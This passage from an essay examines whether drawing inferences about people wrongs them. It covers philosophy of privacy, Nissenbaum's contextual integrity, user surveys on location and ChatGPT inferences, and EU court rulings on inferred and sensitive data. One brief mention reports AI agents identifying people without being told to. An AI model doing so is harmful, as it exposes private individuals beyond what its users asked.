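Of these, knowing is the hardest to defend as a wrong, but some philosophers think a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, which they call doxastic wronging. *A Tale of Two Doctrines* (Basu 2021) distinguishes this from moral encroachment, the idea that moral considerations affect whether a belief is justified. The case for doxastic wronging is that relationships partly consist of what people believe about each other. If Dan decides that Alice is faking her sick days, she may feel wronged even if he never mentions it and treats her exactly as before.

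Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explain why it is puzzling that a belief could wrong someone. Whether a belief is hurtful has no bearing on whether it is true, so hurtfulness looks like the wrong kind of reason to give it up. And if the evidence is poor, that is already reason enough, so morality seems to have nothing to add. They think the idea can still be defended, and their defense draws on P. F. Strawson's work on resentment as a response to the attitudes people show one another.

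Even if beliefs can wrong people, a true, well-supported belief such as the friend's guess may not. Munch offers some support for the view that it can, arguing that the reasons for having privacy rights sometimes also create a duty to suspend judgment about other people's private affairs. The argument assumes that people have enough direct control over their beliefs to do this, which Munch acknowledges is controversial. Ranalli argues in *Suspensive Wronging* that people can also wrong someone by staying undecided about a question that concerns that person. Alice told Dan that she was ill, and she might well resent it if he stayed undecided about whether she was.

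Trying to know is something people do, so a duty against it does not require that they can control their beliefs. Trying distinguishes searching Maya's bag from noticing her glass of water. It also explains why the Holmes case is uncomfortable, since he sets out to discover something that Annabel is trying to hide. But people can try to know something entirely in their minds, where a duty would be intrusive and unenforceable.

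Acting on the inferred knowledge is the least controversial wrong. Brian's call to the newspapers is one example, and an employer's decision not to promote Maya would be another. Mainz accepts that Facebook may act wrongly when it uses inferred political views to target voters, and denies only that the inference itself violates a right to privacy.

A mistaken inference raises a different complaint, which Mainz sets aside by stipulating that the inferences are correct. Few shoppers are pregnant at any one time, so even a fairly accurate model may be wrong about most of the customers it flags. The customers it wrongly flags had no pregnancy to keep secret, and Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief violates someone's privacy. They could still complain if a lender turned them down because of the flag. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt's proposed legal right to reasonable inferences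 addresses this kind of complaint more directly than a right to privacy does.

### When the reasoner may hold no beliefs

It is unclear whether language models, or the simpler programs that score customers, believe anything. If they don't, nobody can be wronged by what is known about them until a person reads the output. Munch and Mainz disagree about statistical inference, but in *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (2023) they jointly argue that people keep their privacy about a matter as long as nobody else forms a warranted belief about it or perceives it. They include perception to cover cases like a drunk man who X-rays a safe, sees a nude photograph in it and dismisses it as a hallucination. He forms no belief, but the owner has still lost some privacy. An unread pregnancy score in a database involves neither a belief nor a perception, so on this account the customer's privacy is intact.

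That sounds too convenient for the supermarket. Hanin notes that Marmor's theory of privacy, which concerns how people present themselves to others, has trouble explaining violations in which private facts reach only machines. One solution is to distinguish a loss of privacy from a violation of the right to it. Munch suggests in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* that the US National Security Agency may have violated people's right to privacy without reducing their privacy. The supermarket's customers might likewise have a complaint about being put at risk, since an employee or a hacker could open the file at any time.

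Trying to find out something private about a person can still wrong them when a model does the inferring, but the one trying is whoever sets the system to work. A manager who commissions a pregnancy model is trying to find out who is pregnant. Mainz's defence of private thought doesn't protect the manager, because training and running a model are actions in the world that people can decide against. Wrongs of this kind don't include inferences that nobody asked for. When an assistant picks up on Alice's illness while adjusting the tone of her email, nobody is trying to learn about her health. Ko and colleagues also found agents that sometimes identified people without being told to. A developer who has seen such results and does nothing about them is at least negligent.

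Acting on the inference doesn't require belief. A program can raise a customer's insurance premium because of a score without anyone ever knowing that she is pregnant. The objection to mistaken inferences applies only in part to a model without beliefs. Such a model can't think badly of Alice in the way Dan can, so she has no insult to resent. But a false note about a chronic illness can lose her a job, and the people who deployed the system are responsible for how carefully they checked it.

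### What purpose adds

The same inference can be acceptable for one purpose and wrong for another. A pharmacy might estimate which customers are pregnant so that it can warn them about a medicine that harms unborn children. A lender might use the same data and calculation to refuse them loans.

Rumbold and Wilson treat a purpose as a reason that can outweigh the right to privacy. A detective hunting a murderer may be justified in uncovering parts of a suspect's life and sharing them with certain colleagues, but not in uncovering everything or telling the whole force. Munch adds that purposes can depend on relationships. Friends and patients accept certain norms when they enter a relationship, and prying shows disrespect for that commitment, so a doctor may ask questions that would be intrusive from an employer. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity similarly judges a flow of information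 by the norms of its social setting.

Another question is whether the reasoner's intention matters, or only the effects. Hanin takes a case of Thomson's in which two people choose a remote park bench for a private talk and an eavesdropper creeps through the bushes to listen. Hanin replaces the eavesdropper with somebody who reads in those bushes every afternoon and overhears by accident. The two people still have their right to privacy, so that right can't come from the listener's motive.

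Munch argues that the intention behind looking into someone's private affairs can make it wrong, and uses an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Buying rat poison harms nobody, but a man who does so to murder his wife already does wrong by buying it, because the purchase is a step in his plan. Munch also argues that prying can be wrong without such a plan, because it risks turning up something that others could abuse, even if it turns up nothing.

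For organisations, risk is a better test than intentions. A company's intentions are hard to establish, and they can change when it hires a new manager or gets into debt, while the scores stay on file. Good intentions don't remove the risk either. Samaritans wanted to prevent suicides, but Radar could have sent the same alert to a bully as to a worried friend. An organisation's stated purpose is still useful, because outsiders can hold the organisation to a public commitment but not to a private motive.

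Purpose matters even in Mainz's account, because of the footnote about deception. If the supermarket set up its loyalty card to detect pregnancies but told customers it was for discounts, it arguably obtained their records by deceit, and the Inference Principle does not cover its inferences. If it set up the card honestly and an analyst had the idea three years later, the principle permits the inference. Mainz accordingly advises policymakers that data protection law should probably not extend to inferences from legitimately obtained information. Purpose limitation would restrict the inference in both cases, because estimating pregnancies is unrelated to offering discounts, whenever someone thinks of it. Rumbold and Wilson's argument also supports restricting both, since customers intended to reveal no more in the second case than in the first.

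## How does contextual integrity judge an inference?

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. It holds that a flow of personal information respects privacy if and only if it follows the norms of the social setting it belongs to. Mainz and Hanin asked what Alice gave up by writing her email. A defender of contextual integrity would ask who ended up knowing what about her, and whether the norms of the setting allow it. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, an article critical of the theory, calls it a dominant view of privacy, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science.

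### Five parameters and a test for new practices

Contextual integrity starts from the claim that privacy is the appropriate flow of information rather than secrecy, so a patient who describes a symptom to a doctor loses no privacy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) points out that people who say society must trade privacy for security or convenience usually assume that privacy means stopping information. If privacy means appropriate flow, much of the security and convenience they want does not conflict with it.

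What counts as appropriate depends on the social context, such as healthcare, education, family or work. Each context has its own roles, activities, purposes and norms, many of them unwritten. People don't ask colleagues what they earn, but they expect the tax office to. Describing such a norm fully takes five parameters:

- the sender of the information
- the recipient, in a particular role, such as doctor or employer
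- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the information type, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes, such as "in confidence", "with consent", "by sale" or "with a warrant"

Nissenbaum requires all five because a change in any one of them can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A street camera changes the transmission principle even if, as its defenders often say, any passer-by could see the same people. You can see a passer-by who is looking at you, but you can't see whoever is behind the camera. For similar reasons, one company that records the contents of your trolley ten times is different from ten shoppers who each glimpse them once.

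A new practice that breaks an established norm counts as a violation at first sight. Almost every innovation would be judged wrong if the analysis stopped there, so the evaluator then compares the old practice with the new one, looking first at the interests of the people affected, then at ethical and political values such as fairness and freedom of speech, and finally at the purposes of the context.

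The level of contextual purposes is the most distinctive part of the theory. Most arguments for medical confidentiality are about harm to the patient, such as embarrassment or losing a job. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear leaks lie to their doctors or stay away, which damages their health and other people's, and so defeats the purpose of healthcare. The same reasoning may favour telling public health officials about an infectious disease without the patient's agreement, because stopping outbreaks is also a purpose of healthcare.

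This comparison initially favors established norms because Nissenbaum presumes that they represent a settled compromise between many interests. She expects critics to call this naive and to say that practices become established because they suit powerful people. In response, she only hopes that the three-level comparison will expose such cases. It may, but because of the presumption, anyone who wants to change a bad norm still has to make the case against it.

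### Applying the parameters to Alice

Alice's sick-day email involves at least two flows of information, and a third if her assistant's provider sells what its model inferred about her.

| Parameter | Email to Dan | Request to the assistant | Sale of a note about her health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice | Alice | The provider |
| Recipient | Dan, as her manager | The provider, as a writing aid | An advertiser |
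| Subject | Alice | Alice and Dan | Alice |
| Information type | Absence through illness | Absence, shift times, Dan's questions | Probable chronic illness |
| Transmission principle | Staff must report absence | In order to get an email drafted | For money |

The email to Dan is a normal flow. Managers need to know who is absent, but in many workplaces they aren't entitled to know the diagnosis, so Alice follows the norm by asking the assistant to leave it out. Her request to the assistant is a newer kind of flow. The nearest established practice is asking a friend to help with an awkward letter, and most people expect the friend not to keep a file on them or repeat what they said. Dan is also a subject of this flow, and he doesn't know about it. The sale is the easiest to judge, because no ordinary norm lets a person who helps with a letter sell guesses about the writer's health.

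The difficult part comes before the sale, when the model concludes that Alice's illness keeps coming back and the provider stores this. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another. Alice sent a request for an email, and the provider's own system produced the conclusion that her illness is chronic, so strictly speaking the inference involves no flow. Alice also could not have attached a condition to that conclusion, such as "in confidence", because it did not exist in any record when she wrote her message. Purpose limitation has much the same problem, since nobody collected the inference.

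It is also unclear which context the assistant belongs to. Alice's message concerns both her work and her health, and her next one may be about her mortgage. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, argue that this difficulty is new. Developers used to build a system for one application and could choose privacy protections to suit it, but a single chatbot now corrects grammar and gives medical guidance. The researchers examined 11 publicly available tools for protecting what people type into chatbots, and all 11 were meant for general use. They recommend, among other things, deploying language models for specific applications. A hospital could deploy an assistant only for staff correspondence, and workplace norms would then plainly apply, but Alice would lose the convenience of using one assistant for everything.

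### The data food chain

Nissenbaum compares inference to a food chain, in which "higher-order" data feed on "lower-order" data. She takes an early example from the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest remarks at a party that the first person who ever confessed to him admitted to a murder. Later another guest mentions having been the first to confess to the priest. Neither remark identifies the murderer on its own, but together they do. Companies now combine data this way on an enormous scale. The American retailer Target, for example, identified pregnant customers from what they bought, and buying premium birdseed has reportedly been linked to paying debts reliably.

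Nissenbaum argues that an evaluator should judge derived information in its own right, by asking whether this recipient may know this type of thing about this person on these conditions. How the recipient derived the information does not settle the question. Companies generally act as if permission to hold data extends to whatever they can infer from it, so a retailer that may hold your shopping records may also hold what it works out from them, on the same terms. Many people feel instead that data should get the protection due to what it can reveal, so records of vitamin and toiletry purchases should be protected like information about pregnancy once they can reveal it. Nissenbaum rejects both as general rules.

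One of her examples is sexual orientation. Suppose the norm is that Facebook may learn a user's orientation only if the user posts it. The company then breaks the norm whether it infers the orientation from the user's friends or buys it from a data broker. To think otherwise, she writes, is to confuse "what is possible with what is morally defensible".

This largely solves the problem of the missing sender. If the norm is that a writing aid may learn about Alice's chronic illness only from Alice, then the provider's note breaches it because nobody sent the information. The analysis needs only a recipient who now holds a certain type of information and a norm about how such recipients may get it, not a flow between two parties at the moment of inference.

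It also conflicts with Mainz's Inference Principle, which assumes that unobjectionable steps lead to an unobjectionable result. Nissenbaum's counterexample is a fertiliser bomb. People can buy the ingredients for ordinary reasons, but nobody would defend making the bomb on the grounds that each ingredient was harmless. Mainz could reply that a bomb kills people and a conclusion does not, so any wrong must come from what somebody does with the conclusion. That reply is reasonable in the case of Tom and his friend's kidneys, but weaker when a company has stored the conclusion where others can act on it.

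The bomb also shows how norms can extend down the chain to ingredients. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security proposed that buyers of larger amounts of ammonium nitrate fertiliser should have to register. Restrictions on Social Security numbers tightened once people understood their role in identity fraud. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, many people demanded tighter limits on the government's access to records of who phones whom. These measures work best when a few identifiable ingredients create most of the danger. They are hard to apply to language models, which can use almost any detail as an ingredient. GPT-4 inferred that a Reddit user was in Melbourne from a complaint about a "hook turn", and it would not be sensible to restrict remarks about road junctions.

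The approach also requires a relevant norm. Nissenbaum only supposes that the norm about Facebook exists, although it is plausible. Most people would accept a norm about who may know of a pregnancy, but probably nobody has one about who may know that Alice likes formal greetings. Data brokers also invent categories, such as "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people with little wealth who live in the countryside. No one could have had a norm about that category before it existed.

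For such cases, Nissenbaum now thinks evaluators can skip the comparison with an older practice and consider interests, values and contextual purposes directly. For the note on Alice, that would go roughly as follows. She might get better-tailored help, but the assistant might also steer her away from a senior post. She can't contest a conclusion she has never seen. A hospital ward also needs sick nurses to stay at home. If nurses learned that asking for help with a sick-day email could give their employer a health record about them, some of them would come to work ill and infect patients. This last argument holds whether or not Alice could have foreseen the inference or meant to waive anything. It counts heavily against giving the note to the hospital, but hardly at all against the assistant choosing a more formal tone.

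Nissenbaum thinks organisations should be open about what they derive, and should have to show that it does no harm and meets people's expectations, though she does not claim this is a full set of recommendations. In 2019 she and three colleagues were developing a concept of "origin" to supplement the theory where information type no longer gives enough protection, which suggests that she did not consider the five parameters sufficient for inferred data.

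### Where purpose fits in the theory

Under purpose limitation, the organisation that collects the data chooses the purpose, within the law, and is then legally bound by that choice. Contextual integrity instead uses the purposes of the social context, such as curing the sick or teaching children. CNIL accepts "analysis of feelings" as part of a properly specified purpose for a language model. Under Nissenbaum's theory, the developer's declaration would count for little, and an evaluator would still have to ask whether analysing people's feelings serves the purposes of the setting where the model does it.

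Unlike purpose limitation, contextual integrity can miss a new use of information, because it describes flows and a new use need not involve a new flow. Suppose Alice tells her assistant about a chronic illness so that it can plan her week around it, and a year later the provider starts using this information to set her subscription price. The sender, recipient, subject and information type are all the same as before. The transmission principle could include the purpose, as *Position* (Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, 2025) does when it describes a patient who gives a doctor medical data for a check-up. But the purpose would then share a single parameter with conditions such as consent and confidentiality.

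The computer scientist Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, has urged her to add use as a sixth parameter, because American privacy rules for health and finance often refer to it. Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was "increasingly persuaded". She was worried about company takeovers, which let a buyer obtain another firm's data even if the rules would have restricted or forbidden a transfer between the two. Adding use would bring contextual integrity close to purpose limitation, except that companies would not decide which uses are acceptable.

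### Borrowing the vocabulary

AI researchers have based tests and training methods on contextual integrity, aiming to make language models more discreet. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine such works and concluded that they use the theory's terms without its substance. Seven described information flows with all five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others measured outcomes such as leaks of sensitive data or breaches of regulations. None compared flows with actual social norms or mentioned the three-level assessment.

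Most of the disagreement is about what can substitute for a norm. Some works used laws such as HIPAA, the American health privacy statute. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that legal conduct can still violate privacy, for example when someone photographs a stranger on a train. Other works asked people what they thought was acceptable, and the objection is that preferences are not norms either. A patient may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases, but the rule may still be right. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also warn that a model's judgment of whether a flow is appropriate can change if someone paraphrases the question or reorders the answer options, so it is a poor substitute too.

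The objection matters for inference because a method that looks only for sensitive data will miss most inferences. If a filter removed "off sick" from Alice's message, a model might still work out a good deal from a missed early handover and a manager who asks too many questions.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu themselves say that these problems do not make the existing work obsolete, and that parts of the framework are useful for checking compliance or gauging preferences, as long as researchers describe their results that way. Nissenbaum writes that someone may accept the claim that privacy is appropriate flow and reject the rest of the framework, and that designers of a system for a narrow setting may sometimes fix one parameter and vary the others. She also cites American health and finance regulations as evidence that real norms have the structure she describes, so laws are at least a clue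 to norms.

In practice, no one has a list of privacy norms to test a model against. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu suggest that agreeing on norms may take deliberation among experts such as academics, government representatives and industry professionals. That would be slow, and models would meanwhile go on drawing inferences that the experts had not discussed. Surveys are a quicker way to get evidence about norms, though they measure opinions.

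### Places and what they reveal

Nissenbaum admits that the theory has trouble with what she calls data primitives, such as mouse clicks, GPS coordinates and sensor readings. People have norms about information that means something to them, but raw signals usually don't have such meaning. Readings of light, heat and motion can show where people are and how many are in a room. Yet she describes a manufacturer of light and temperature controls for large buildings who insisted that privacy was irrelevant because the sensors recorded only those readings.

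Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, tested how much it matters what location data reveals about a person. They showed short scenarios to about 1,500 people from a nationally representative US panel and asked "Is this OK?" Respondents answered on a slider scored from −100 (definitely not OK) to +100 (definitely OK). The scenarios varied who obtained a person's location data and from what source, such as a phone signal or a number-plate reader. One group read only which place the data revealed, for example a medical clinic. Another group also read how long the tracking lasted. The last group's scenarios added an inference, such as whether the person had a chronic illness. These are the average ratings.

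| What the scenario mentioned | All recipients | FBI | Commercial service such as Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | −28.7 | 0.0 | −47.1 |
| Place and duration | −36.0 | −11.2 | −46.1 |
| Place, duration and inference | −46.2 | −35.7 | −46.8 |

Respondents disliked the commercial service even without an inference, and adding one barely changed their ratings. Ratings of the FBI were neutral in the group that read only about the place, lower in the group that also read about duration, and much lower in the group that read about an inference as well. Longer tracking lowered ratings in the group that read about duration, but this effect mostly disappeared in the group that also read about an inference. Martin and Nissenbaum conclude that people worry about prolonged tracking because of what it can reveal.

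The ratings did not closely follow the legal categories of sensitive data. Respondents objected most to inferences about voting and attending protests. They gave similar ratings to inferring chronic illness from clinic visits and inferring someone's friends from café visits, although the GDPR gives special protection to health data but not to data about friendships. However, the differences between these scenarios were small on a 200-point scale, and who received the data mattered more.

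In a follow-up with about 300 online workers, one version said only that somebody acquired location data, and the other added that they used it to work out whether a person was at a particular place. The added detail lowered approval of the FBI from +30 to +12 and approval of collection through a mapping app from +25 to −7. Most apps ask for permission in the vaguer terms. A person who taps "allow" for "location" has probably not thought about liquor stores and clinics, so their consent is weak evidence that they accept what a company infers from the data.

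The surveys don't isolate inference perfectly. A scenario in which an employer tracks someone to find out whether they have a drinking problem includes an inference but also suggests a hostile use, and respondents may have objected mainly to the use. The researchers asked "Is this OK?" to learn about norms more than personal preferences, but they say this needs more work.

### What ChatGPT users thought of inferences about themselves

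The location scenarios were about imaginary people, but for *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed people inferences from their own conversations. Alice's email is modelled on the example that opens their paper.

The researchers built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history, for example that a user woke up with a fever again, and then draws conclusions that go beyond them, for example that the user may feel under pressure to work while ill. It links each conclusion to the messages behind it and scores how sensitive the conclusion seems. Eighteen regular ChatGPT users in the United States explored what the tool had inferred about them. Each picked one inference that stood out in each of six categories, such as identity, relationships and goals, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining one from each category. One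 person had too few inferences in one category, which left 215 in total. The participants rated these on several five-point scales and then discussed them in interviews.

The participants were mostly comfortable with the inferences, giving an average rating of 3.97 out of 5, and reported much more interest than distress. One said the tool was almost like a journal. But 14 of the 18 rated at least one inference 1 or 2 for comfort. A woman who had written about caring for someone while doing intensive coursework saw an inference about her perseverance under strain, and it brought back the struggles of that time. She had not realised how much she had shared with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

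Participants were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that also surprised them. Their average comfort was 1.74 for the 23 inferences they rated both intrusive and surprising, and 3.17 for the 12 they rated intrusive but unsurprising. In the interviews, 15 participants were troubled more by how the system could have known something than by what it knew. This supports Hanin's view that it matters whether a person could have predicted an inference. It also suggests that companies could easily reduce discomfort by getting people used to being profiled, but the resulting comfort would be little evidence that the profiling was appropriate.

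#### Accurate and still unwelcome

Participants considered 166 of the inferences accurate, but thought 23 of these, or about 14%, were not useful for the system to know. Monteiro and colleagues call this an overstep. People gave three kinds of reasons. Twelve participants described information from one part of life turning up in another, like the person who used ChatGPT mainly for work and did not think it needed to remember anything about family. Nine couldn't see why the system needed the inference. One of them agreed with a conclusion about her planning habits but could not understand "why it would want to know that". Five objected because the subject was sensitive, including one who mentioned the political climate after seeing an inference about legal records that related to gender identity.

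Contextual integrity explains these reactions better than accuracy does. The first reason is almost a textbook case of information leaving its context. The question of need is closer to data protection law, under which organisations may collect no more data than their purpose requires.

Participants were uncomfortable with 15 inferences that they thought were accurate and 22 that they thought were wrong. For example, the tool had treated details in a job advertisement as facts about the applicant who pasted it in, and had recorded one person's single request as a habit. Another participant had brainstormed ideas for a course called "acting for business", and the tool recorded an interest in acting. Most participants said in some way that their comfort depended on whether the use of an inference matched their reason for sharing the original text. This is very close to purpose limitation, applied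 to the inference as well as to the message.

#### Who may use an inference

The participants also rated their comfort with three uses of each inference. The average was 3.75 if the AI platform used it to improve future conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 if third-party tools used it to take actions for the user. Even the nine participants with the strongest general concerns about privacy gave the platform's use an average of 3.56. Participants explained that they had chosen the platform and got something in return, which wasn't true of the advertisers or third-party tools. They were least willing to share inferences about relationships and most willing to share inferences about interests. Several wanted inferences to expire once a task was over, and some wanted the platform to ask before it passed anything on.

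The low score for third-party tools is the least certain of the three. About half of the participants found the idea of third-party tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and for 137 of the 215 inferences, people gave the two the same rating.

The sample limits how far these figures generalize. The 18 participants were mostly young and very familiar with AI, and 15 of them used language models every day. They had also agreed to run their chat histories through a researcher's tool, so people strongly opposed to that presumably did not sign up. The 215 inferences were not chosen at random either. Participants picked about half because they stood out, and the tool picked the rest because they seemed sensitive. The tool also only approximates what a company might infer, because Monteiro and colleagues could not see how ChatGPT models its users.

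Even so, these users were much more comfortable than the respondents in the location surveys. The recipient and the benefit are the more likely explanation, since the ChatGPT users were judging a service they liked and the survey respondents were judging employers, data brokers and the FBI. In both studies people were hostile to commercial outsiders. Thinking about oneself instead of a stranger is an unlikely explanation, because in a pilot for the location surveys Martin and Nissenbaum found that people rated tracking as less acceptable when the scenario said "you".

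The ChatGPT study paired each recipient with one typical use in its questions, so we can't tell whether people cared more about who had the inference or what it was for. The difference matters now that OpenAI, as Monteiro and colleagues note, has introduced personalised advertisements based on the context of conversations. When a platform uses an inference to choose an advertisement, the recipient is the company that participants trusted most, but the use is one they disliked. The study did not ask about that combination. The five parameters don't capture it well either, unless the transmission principle includes the purpose or Nissenbaum adds use as a sixth parameter.

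## Does European data protection law reach inferences?

A company that records a conclusion about an identifiable person is almost always processing personal data under EU law. If the conclusion concerns a subject such as health or sexual orientation, the stricter rules for special category data usually apply too, even if the company inferred it from data that isn't sensitive. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which tells national courts how to interpret EU law, settled most of these questions in a series of rulings between 2014 and 2025. It has not directly decided whether the compatibility test applies when someone draws an inference, or only when they reuse the data behind it.

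### Is an inference personal data?

The GDPR defines personal data as any information "relating to" an identified or identifiable person. An inference that Alice has a recurring illness seems to relate to Alice, but a 2014 CJEU ruling gave companies some grounds to argue that it does not.

That case, known as *YS*, concerned people who had applied for residence permits in the Netherlands and wanted to see the internal memos about their applications. Each memo listed facts such as the applicant's name, nationality and religion, then analysed how immigration law applied to them. The judges held that the facts were personal data but the analysis was not, because it was information about how the authority had applied the law. They also reasoned that the right of access lets people check whether an organisation's data about them are correct, and an applicant can't check a legal analysis in that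 way. A company could similarly argue that the inference "probably chronically ill" is its own analysis of Alice's messages.

The argument became much harder to make after *Nowak* (2017). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for his marked script. The judges decided that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. They held that "any information" includes opinions and assessments, as long as these relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect. The comments related to Nowak in all three ways, because their content assessed his performance, their purpose was to record that assessment, and they could affect his career. They were conclusions drawn from material Nowak had supplied, so they closely resemble a note about Alice's health.

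In 2023 the CJEU ruled on a man's request for a copy of his data from an Austrian credit agency. The judges remarked that personal data include information that results from processing other personal data, such as an assessment of somebody's ability to pay. This description covers inferred data, although the judges did not use that term.

The latest ruling on the definition of personal data is the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, treated the comments as personal data. A lower EU court faulted it for not examining their content, purpose or effect. The CJEU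 held that this examination was unnecessary because the comments expressed their writers' opinions, and an opinion is always closely linked to the person who holds it.

This shortcut doesn't help the person an opinion describes. If Dan tells his own assistant that Alice is unreliable, the remark is automatically Dan's personal data, but Alice has to show that it relates to her through its content, purpose or effect. Any one of the three is enough, as the law firm Clifford Chance points out in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), so she can do this easily. Having three options matters more for labels with no obvious meaning. If a retailer puts Alice in "segment 14" and charges her more because of it, the label relates to her through its effect, even though it describes nothing about her on its face.

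The judges also held that coded data may be anonymous, and so not personal data, for a recipient who has no realistic way of finding out who the people are. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, calls this a relative approach. AI makes identification realistic for many more recipients. Lermen and colleagues' agent named two thirds of the forum users it investigated, for a few dollars each. An unchanged file of coded profiles that was anonymous for a small firm five years ago may now be personal data for the same firm.

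All of these cases concerned records. If an assistant infers from Alice's message that she is wary of Dan, makes one line more formal and keeps nothing, it has processed her message, which is personal data, but there is no separate conclusion for her to see, correct or delete. In practice, most of the GDPR's individual rights over an inference apply only once someone stores it.

### When is it special category data?

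The GDPR bans the processing of special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. The exceptions don't include a company's legitimate interests, the legal basis for much ordinary commercial processing. If a court decides that a company holds special category data, the company may therefore have to get explicit consent or stop processing the data.

The leading case on sensitive inferences is *OT* (2022), from Lithuania. According to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*, a man covered by an anti-corruption law was sanctioned for failing to declare his interests. The authorities published such declarations online, including the name of the person's spouse, cohabitee or partner. A partner's name isn't in itself sensitive, but readers can often deduce somebody's sexual orientation from it, so the CJEU held that publishing the name counted as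 processing special category data. The GDPR protects data "revealing" sensitive facts, and the judges took this to include data that reveal them indirectly, through "an intellectual operation involving deduction or cross-referencing" (quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*).

Meta v Bundeskartellamt (2023) applied this to online tracking. Meta had been collecting data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps and linking it to their accounts, and the German competition authority had ordered it to stop doing so without consent. The CJEU held that this can be processing of special category data if the visits reveal something sensitive, as a visit to a dating site for gay men might. It doesn't matter whether the revealed information is correct, or whether the company was trying to find out anything sensitive. The court also held that if a company collects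 sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at the time, the ban covers the whole set, even if it contains only one sensitive item.

In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), a German pharmacist sued a competitor for selling medicines through Amazon without customers' explicit consent to the use of their data. The medicines were available only from pharmacies but did not need a prescription, so a customer might have been buying them for a relative. The CJEU held that the order details were still health data, because a certain degree of probability that the medicine is for the customer is enough.

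The same day, the CJEU ruled in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, who had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The judges accepted that he might have made that fact public, but held that this didn't allow Meta to process other data about his orientation, obtained from outside its platform, for personalised advertising. Rumbold and Wilson would presumably approve, since they argue that publishing one fact doesn't waive a person's rights over others. The ruling is harder to reconcile with Mainz's Inference Principle, although the dispute was about other data, not what could be inferred from his statement.

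Alice's message would be sensitive even without these rulings. In 2003 the CJEU held that a Swedish churchgoer had published health data by writing online that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds, and "off sick" is much the same kind of information. The newer rulings matter more for messages that don't mention health, such as a request for a week of low-potassium recipes.

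#### The cost of the broad reading

If data is sensitive whenever it permits a sensitive inference, almost all data is sensitive. A surname or home address can suggest ethnicity or religion, and a meal order may indicate a religious diet or an illness. Applied literally, the rule would require a grocer to find an exception to the ban, probably explicit consent, before delivering bananas to someone who should avoid them for medical reasons.

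*CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data*, a briefing on *OT* by the law firm VBB, warns that deleting the sensitive fields from a database may not be enough to avoid the rule, because the controller also has to check whether its system uses proxies or inferences. It adds that such inferences will probably be particularly hard to eliminate in machine learning.

No regulator treats every grocery order as health data. Companies therefore have to guess which sensitive inferences will get them into trouble, and the people concerned have to rely on a regulator's choice of cases. Engelmann and Nissenbaum's criticism of categories applies here with some force. A special category works only if it is limited, and explicit consent would soon mean little if people had to give it for everything.

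Judges will probably have to limit which inferences the law covers, and the rulings have already excluded the most obvious limits. Covering only deliberate inferences, or only accurate ones, would conflict with the Meta judgment. That judgment protects people even against a worthless model's conclusions, which makes sense if the worry is that somebody will act on them. *Lindenapotheke* would allow a minimum probability, but the judges did not say how high it should be. If a model flags users as chronically ill and is right about a third of them, it is not obvious whether that is "a certain degree of probability", although it is more than six times the 5% base rate used earlier.

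The facts of the cases suggest another limit, because they involved deductions anybody could make, such as a man's orientation from his husband's name or an illness from a medicine. No ruling has yet dealt with a sensitive fact that only a statistical model could find. A court could hold that data are sensitive only if an ordinary reader would deduce the sensitive fact or the controller actually does. The relative approach to identification offers a loose precedent, since judges already accept that the same file can be personal data for one company and not for another. Under such a rule, the grocer could deliver bananas freely but would need an exception to the ban once it searched its orders for kidney patients. The rule would place the legal burden on inference itself, arguably the right place for it, but it would also make people's protection depend on what a company does out of sight.

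### Does the compatibility test cover drawing the inference?

Article 6(4) of the GDPR, which contains the compatibility test, concerns processing for "a purpose other than that for which the personal data have been ...". A company could read this narrowly to mean that it must test any new use of Alice's messages, which it collected, but may freely conclude that she is chronically ill, because it did not collect that conclusion.

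The trouble with this reading is that drawing a conclusion from a message requires using it, and the GDPR's definition of processing includes any "use". If a provider runs last year's chats through a model to find users who are ill, it is reusing the chats, and the test applies before any note about Alice exists. A 2022 judgment supports this. Digi, a Hungarian internet provider, had copied customers' data into a test database after a server fault, and the CJEU treated the copying as further processing. It found that testing and correcting errors was compatible with Digi's original purpose of providing the service, although Digi had broken a separate rule by keeping the copy after the tests. If copying data into another database can be further processing, it is hard to see why searching chats for signs of illness would not be.

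The better answer is that the test covers drawing an inference, but only through the inputs. It depends mainly on why the company is using the message, and less on what the company learns. When the assistant infers that Alice is ill to get the tone of her email right, it uses her message for the purpose she sent it for, so there is no new purpose to test. When the provider searches for ill users to sell to an advertiser, it has a new purpose and would fail the test, even though the model might reach the same conclusion about Alice in both cases. Purpose limitation can therefore stop a company from looking for something, but it can't stop a model from inferring it during permitted work.

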